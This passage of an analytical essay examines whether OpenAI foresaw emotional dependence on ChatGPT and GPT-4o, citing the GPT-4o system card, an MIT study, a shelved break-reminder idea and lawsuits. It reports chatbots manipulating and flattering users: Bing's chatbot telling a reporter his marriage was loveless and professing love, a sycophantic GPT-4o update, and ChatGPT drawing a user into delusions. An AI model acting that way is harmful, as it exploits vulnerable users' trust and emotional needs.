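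That defence became weaker within three months. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority acted against Replika, and Luka's response left many users grieving. In the same month Microsoft's Bing chatbot, a general-purpose product that ran on an OpenAI model, told Kevin Roose, a married reporter, that he and his wife didn't love each other and that he was in love with the chatbot. Although one conversation is weak evidence of a widespread danger, it was good evidence that a model could produce such replies when nobody had set out to build a companion.

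*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* analysed Replika posts that were all online by 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The most serious companion case, Sewell's death, came later, in February 2024. His mother didn't sue until October, so OpenAI probably couldn't have taken his death into account when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

OpenAI did have warnings from its own testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that GPT-4o's new voice became so flirtatious in a May demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their access ended. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI that spring, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Her brief remark came after the harm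 had become news and doesn't establish who at OpenAI had foreseen what.

The August system card is stronger evidence because OpenAI wrote it before the known deaths of ChatGPT users. It reports that one tester told GPT-4o, "This is our last day together." Such remarks appeared benign to OpenAI, but it wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. OpenAI wrote that people might form relationships with the model and need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. It promised further study and called for research with more varied users.

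In the card, OpenAI gave a careful warning about a possible harm. After publishing it, the company couldn't reasonably say that emotional dependence on a general-purpose assistant was unforeseeable. But OpenAI hadn't measured dependence, so the card doesn't show that the company knew it was hurting people. The card also appeared about three months after GPT-4o's launch, when many people were already using the model.

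### Did gradual release work?

OpenAI deserves some credit for beginning the studies with MIT in the autumn of 2024 and later publishing the results. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, so it had been releasing assistants and collecting feedback for almost two years without looking for this harm.

Ordinary feedback is unlikely to reveal dependence. An attached user who comes back every day looks like a success, and ChatGPT's ratings don't include the views of friends that user no longer calls.

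A talk in *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), from STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, argues that developers should release more capable models in smaller steps and watch more closely how people use them. That could work well for harms that show up quickly, but dependence may take months to develop, and OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o. By the end of a six-month study of one version's users, OpenAI would have replaced that version, possibly more than once.

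OpenAI also may not have needed a public release to learn about the risk. The first clear signs came from people who tested the voice feature before its release. OpenAI could also have run a trial like MIT's with a few hundred testers before launch. Finding the rare, heavily attached users did require data from a very large number of people, so the company learned something from gradual release that it probably couldn't have learned from a small trial. Raine, citing press reports, told senators that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. If so, the company was relying on public feedback for some of what it should have learned from testing.

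A company that learns from releasing a product also has to act on what it learns. The researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company shelved the idea for months, until it had heard how badly some users were affected. Those colleagues had a point, since the study's link between heavy use and bad outcomes may not be causal, but the company didn't need proof of causation to try a precaution as easy and mild as a break reminder.

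The best-known cases against OpenAI concern events in 2025 or later, which fits the view that the earliest assistants did little emotional harm. In an amended complaint published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, says ChatGPT was a useful tool for nearly two years before it drew him into delusions in May 2025. If he is right, ChatGPT became dangerous for him because of changes made after its original release. OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update by the end of April, so that update alone can't explain what he describes.

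The lack of earlier cases is only modestly reassuring. An August 2025 review in Psychiatric Times found that nobody was systematically monitoring chatbots for harm. Before the Raines sued, few bereaved families would have thought to look for an explanation in a chatbot used for homework.
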